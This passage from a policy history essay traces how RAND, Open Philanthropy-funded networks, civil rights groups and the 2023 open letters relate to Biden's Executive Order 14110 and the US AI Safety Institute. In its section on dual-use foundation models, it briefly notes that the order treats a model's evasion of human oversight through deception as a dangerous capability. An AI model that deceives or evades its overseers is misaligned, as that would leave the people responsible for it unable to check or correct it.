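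One of critics' three main complaints was that the network would draw Congress's attention to distant risks and away from the harm AI was already doing. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions and leaves the agenda to the fellows and their hosts. His examples of their work included checking AI tools for fairness, and one fellow had helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests. Horizon also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

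Critics also complained that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that limits on who may work on risky AI would give today's leaders an advantage. Open Philanthropy answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help smaller rivals. Which of them is right depends on the rule. A rule that applies only above a very high compute threshold spares small companies until they need to train models that large, and then they face the same costs with less money to pay them.

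The third complaint was about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. According to the Examiner, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Zwetsloot said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes.

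These replies are credible as far as they go. By the Examiner's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. But a donor can affect policy without choosing placements or giving instructions. Paying for experts in AI and biotechnology makes it more likely that lawmakers will hear about the dangers of both. The effect may also last. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable charity evaluation, reported that every fellow who had completed the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service.

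None of this shows that Horizon fellows shaped the order. Congressional staff do not write executive orders, and no published account names a Horizon fellow who helped draft this one. The evidence that RAND influenced the order is stronger.

### RAND's part in the order

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the open letters influenced the order, that a network funded by Open Philanthropy influenced it, and that the letters and the order both drew on a community of people who had worried about advanced AI for years. If the third is true, the order could resemble the pause letter even if no official had read the letter.

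The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, held senior technology posts in Biden's White House until June 2022, and Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had worked there with him. Their public testimony makes it possible to follow some of the order's ideas from before the pause letter:

- **8 March 2023:** Two weeks before the date on the pause letter, Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, asked senators to consider a regulatory framework for AI and rules for tracking the hardware used to build it. He also recommended watermarking in the AI systems that the government buys or develops.
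- **22 June:** In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he proposed that companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. His example of a large training run was one of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- **19 September:** Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, repeated that figure as a possible threshold for security rules. He also proposed reporting of clusters, independent safety assessments, a protected way to share safety problems, identity checks on customers of gene synthesis companies, and screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences.

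The order also used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as its general threshold for reporting. The pause letter contains no such number, so RAND is a much more likely source than the letter. Matheny's March testimony also shows that tracking computing power, one of the letter's most distinctive ideas, had reached the Senate before the letter came out.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also had these ideas. In comments in July 2023, it recommended tracking data centres that could train the most powerful models and checking who used them (CNAS, 2023). Officials could have taken the general approach from RAND, CNAS or their own earlier work.

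The Examiner reports that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". A RAND spokesperson later described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. In December Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the rules on powerful models. Both descriptions appear in a 2024 letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee.

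RAND says it advised the White House on the order, but how much of the text it wrote is disputed. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* calls RAND's researchers key influences on the order's requirements, but it was relaying Politico's report, so it doesn't add independent support.

Cruz went further and wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. This overstates the match. Alstott wanted independent assessors to review powerful models at several stages and suggested holding back any that were not safe enough. The order made developers report their own test results and gave no agency the power to stop a release. Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing, when he may already have known what was in the draft.

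Open Philanthropy made two grants to RAND, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. One was $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the other, for $10.5 million, to October 2023. The larger grant came too late to have paid for much work on the executive order, which was signed that month. Matheny and Alstott also had White House experience and contacts that did not depend on the grants, and Matheny was calling for hardware tracking months before the larger grant.

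The people in the network were nevertheless closely connected. Matheny had founded CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Zwetsloot had been on the launch team, and had served on Horizon's board. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was also one of the five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement. These links fit well with a shared community, but they are not evidence that its members coordinated the letters with the order.

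### The inquiries and the 2026 documents

Within weeks of Politico's December report, the House science committee wrote to NIST with concerns about how research from groups like RAND might affect the agency's new work on AI safety, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

In July 2024, Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation to ask whether they had used outside-funded staff to carry out the order. In September he turned to the drafting, asking RAND to explain its role and to name everyone there who had worked on it. Later that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, in particular Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls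 Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). After he became the committee's chairman, he questioned the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, about its support for the order, which Trump had by then revoked.

Cruz's letters contain allegations and requests for documents, not findings, and some of the allegations are careless. He told RAND that Open Philanthropy was the "charitable arm" of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also treated the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans, though its requirements to report test results and computing clusters have little to do with censorship. He agreed with Horizon about the shortage of expertise it says it exists to fix. Founders Pledge quotes him saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

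The dispute has continued since the order ended and since Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show how Ben Buchanan, later Biden's special adviser on AI, had joined the White House. Matheny hired him from CSET under the same 1970 act. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021.

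The records show who hired Buchanan, but not that a donor told him what to do, and the Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month for his White House work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts.

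Matheny left the White House in June 2022, so he must have hired Buchanan at least nine months before the pause letter. This network's access to the White House therefore did not depend on the letters, however much or little it influenced Biden's AI policy.

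## Executive Order 14110 and the US AI Safety Institute

Biden went through the final text with his aides on Thursday 26 October 2023. Boak and O'Brien report that the White House had set aside half an hour for the meeting, but it lasted 70 minutes. Biden signed the order the following Monday. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted almost 20,000 words and 136 deliverables, including reports, guidance documents and proposed regulations. Only two US executive orders are longer, and both concern the manual for courts-martial.

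Much of the order covers matters neither letter raised, such as visas, patents and veterans' health care. The provisions closest to the letters are mostly in section 4, on safety and security.

### The letter's requests and the order's text

The table compares the pause letter's requests with the text of *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023).

| Pause letter's request | What the order did | Result |
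|---|---|---|
| A pause in training above GPT-4, imposed by governments if necessary | Nothing | Absent |
| New regulators for AI | Set up a White House council to coordinate existing agencies | Absent |
| Tracking of powerful models and computing clusters | Required reports to the government | Adopted |
| Watermarking and provenance | Ordered guidance on labelling AI content, but put no duty on companies | Partly adopted |
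| Auditing and certification | Ordered guidance and benchmarks for audits, but no certification | Partly adopted |
| Liability for harm | Restated that existing law applies to AI | Absent |
| Public money for technical safety research | Ordered testing facilities and at least four new AI research institutes, but no fund for safety research | Partly adopted |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Ordered studies of AI's effect on jobs and guidance for employers | Partly adopted |

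Two of the three absences are weak evidence of what the White House thought of the letter. A president can't rewrite liability law or give a new regulator binding powers without Congress, which also controls research money, and Biden made the whole order subject to available funds. The missing pause is stronger evidence, because Biden could have asked companies to slow down without any new legal power, and the order contains no such request. The closest it comes to a control on training is a study, in which the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to recommend ways of regulating models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

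The order includes loss of control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", though it does not use the word "extinction". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), is trained on broad data and is useful for many purposes. It must also be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to perform them well. The order gives three examples of these tasks, which are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

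That third example is the closest the order comes to the fears behind the letters, but it is much narrower. The pause letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The example concerns a particular model that hides what it is doing from the people responsible for it, which a laboratory can test for. The wording suggests that the drafters knew the technical research on deceptive AI and were not just paraphrasing an open letter.

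### The reporting rule

Section 4.2 put duties directly on private companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that presidents normally use to move government contracts to the front of the queue or to pay for extra manufacturing capacity. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to develop them, to report on:

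- their training activities and plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run for biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, which the companies had also promised in July to look for. This interim rule apparently did not require companies to run any tests.

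Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was. The Commerce Department could set the technical thresholds and revise them. In the meantime, Biden set three:

- 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute for models in general
- 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections

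The cluster rule covered machines that could produce a reportable general model within weeks. A cluster running at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would reach the general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall short of a cluster's theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it the same run would take 29 days. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so the same cluster could reach it in under 17 minutes at full speed.

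The letter's threshold was GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, though Epoch labels the figure low-precision. By that estimate, the order's general threshold was almost five times GPT-4's training compute. A company could have trained a model with four times as much compute as GPT-4, which the letter's signatories wanted to stop, and stayed below the order's threshold.

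With the general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Biden was preparing for the generation of models after the one that had alarmed the letter's signatories. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above the threshold is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. The threshold may thus never have applied to a finished, public model while the order was in force. It could still have applied to work in progress, since companies also had to report planned training, and xAI presumably did much of Grok-3's training before the revocation.

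Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. These rules addressed a separate national security concern about what foreigners might do with American computers, and an open letter is not needed to explain them.

### Watermarking as a test case

The letter and the executive order both address watermarking, but this resemblance is only weak evidence that the letter influenced the order. The letter called for watermarking in March, the companies pledged it in July, and in October Biden told the Commerce Department to report on ways of labelling AI content and then to write guidance. That sequence can make it look as if the idea reached Biden from the letter.

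Two other influences could each explain the watermarking provision without the letter. Jason Matheny of RAND had recommended watermarking to senators before the letter appeared, and Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's own interest to fake images and cloned voices.

The letter gave two reasons for watermarking. Many people in 2023 shared the first, which was to tell real material from synthetic. The second, tracing leaked models, was more unusual, and the order's section on synthetic content omits it. Biden also used the section to ask for ways to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent, and to have agencies authenticate their own digital content so that the public could trust official announcements. The letter mentions none of these aims. The section's likeness to the letter is too general to show influence, and it looks like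 the work of a White House worried about fakes.

The order was also weaker on this point than the July pledge, in which the companies had promised to develop the tools themselves. Commerce had 240 days to write its report and another 180 to turn it into guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label their content. If each office had used all its time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after the revocation.

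### Pressure from civil rights and labour groups

There is better evidence that labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with existing harms. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union told Boak and O'Brien that the group wanted to hold "the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable".

Large parts of the order match these concerns. Biden told the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI, and the housing department to do the same for tenant screening. The order also called for guidance to states that use algorithms to decide who gets public benefits, on letting people appeal to a human. The Labor Department also had to consult unions and write principles for employers on job losses, working conditions and staff monitoring. The order's statement of policy says workers need "a seat at the table, including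 through collective bargaining".

The caution about the letters applies here too, because the civil rights provisions also had a source inside the government. Biden named the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework as steps the order would build on. The section on workers is harder to trace to the Blueprint, since none of its five principles is about jobs or unions. That section may be the clearest sign of the groups' pressure, though Biden was a longstanding ally of organised labour and might have included it anyway.

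The groups did not get everything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the Blueprint, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border, was one of the hardest problems for the federal government. The order itself set no limits on such use, but Biden asked the attorney general to report within a year on AI in areas such as sentencing, surveillance and crime prediction, and to recommend limits where appropriate.

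### The organisers' claims and Chilson's objection

The Future of Life Institute has been fairly modest about its part in the order. Its headline claim is that the letter "sparked a global debate". *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), published a year after the letter's date, describes growing global alarm and a "flurry of regulatory activity". It lists Biden's order with the British AI safety summit and the European Union's AI Act, but does not claim that the letter caused any of them. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, welcomed the new policies but complained that companies had sped up instead of pausing and still faced little or no liability when people misused their systems.

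Six months after the pause letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credited it with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. The article then listed later developments, including the safety commitments the White House obtained from technology companies. Aguirre dismissed those commitments as "not nearly up to the task". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the letter had backfired by costing its authors credibility with AI developers. He was hardly neutral, since Inflection had signed the July commitments and the letter had called for companies like his to stop work.

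The Future of Life Institute also kept campaigning as if it had not yet got what it wanted. On 25 October 2023, the day before Biden's final review, it and the youth group Encode Justice published another open letter, this time calling for AI licensing, which the order did not include.

From the other side, Neil Chilson argued that the order did far too much. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, when he testified to a House subcommittee in March 2024. Chilson accepted that Biden could direct how the government itself used AI. His main objection was to the reporting rule, for three reasons:

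- The Defense Production Act exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to let a president oversee an industry indefinitely.
- Making laws is the job of Congress, which was already considering dozens of AI bills.
- There was no emergency, because American AI was advancing quickly and led the world.

The first argument is the strongest. Biden cited the act only in general terms, so Chilson had to guess which provision Biden was relying on. He thought it was most likely one that the government usually uses to survey industrial capacity. A demand for information about AI models somewhat resembles such a survey, but a continuing duty to report safety tests resembles it less. The argument about emergencies is weaker. Rapid progress isn't reassuring if the worry is that the technology will help people make weapons, and officials can't easily judge that danger without information from the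 companies.

Chilson also warned that voluntary guidance tends to become law, because regulators and courts use it to decide whether a company behaved reasonably. His testimony helps explain why the order required reports but did not halt training. If the reporting requirement was open to legal challenge, a compulsory halt would have been much more so. The White House might have rejected a moratorium on legal grounds even if it took the letter seriously.

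### The US AI Safety Institute

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, as the British government opened its AI safety summit. Biden had signed the order two days earlier, and it does not mention an AI Safety Institute. The institute would be part of NIST and take on much of the work the order had given the agency, such as writing guidelines for red-teaming and for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Britain was setting up its own AI Safety Institute at the same time.

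The United States and Britain created similar bodies within days of each other, which makes the letters' role harder to judge. The timing suggests contact between officials of the two allied governments. The letters may still have had an indirect effect by influencing British policy. In September, Aguirre had told Axios that he saw the British process as the best hope of slowing AI down.

The institute had an initial budget of $10 million and no direct regulatory authority, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page. Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. NIST also assembled a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and advocacy groups to advise on the order's priorities, including red-teaming and watermarking, according to Nover's *Biden preaches AI safety*. In August 2024 Anthropic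 and OpenAI signed formal agreements with the institute. It later evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart, in the two governments' first joint test. The order had required companies to submit their own test results, while the agreements let government staff test models themselves, but only with the companies' consent.

Both letters' organisers openly supported the institute once it existed. In April 2024 the Center for AI Safety and the Federation of American Scientists helped lead a joint appeal to Congress to fund NIST's AI work, including the institute. The more than 80 signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, Microsoft and OpenAI (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The appeal is documented lobbying by the organisers for part of Biden's AI policy, but it came almost six months after the order. It also shows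 that the institute posed little threat to anyone, since groups that wanted AI development halted and companies that were racing ahead with it could sign the same appeal.

### After the revocation

The institute remained in place after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre stayed inside NIST as the industry's main point of contact for testing, according to NIST (2025).

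In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Biden's order had asked for less access but made reporting compulsory. Officials told the centre in June to pause publishing its model reviews while they carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September.

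The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. It has no permanent director. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that Chris Fall resigned after about three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings.

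According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate still includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI.
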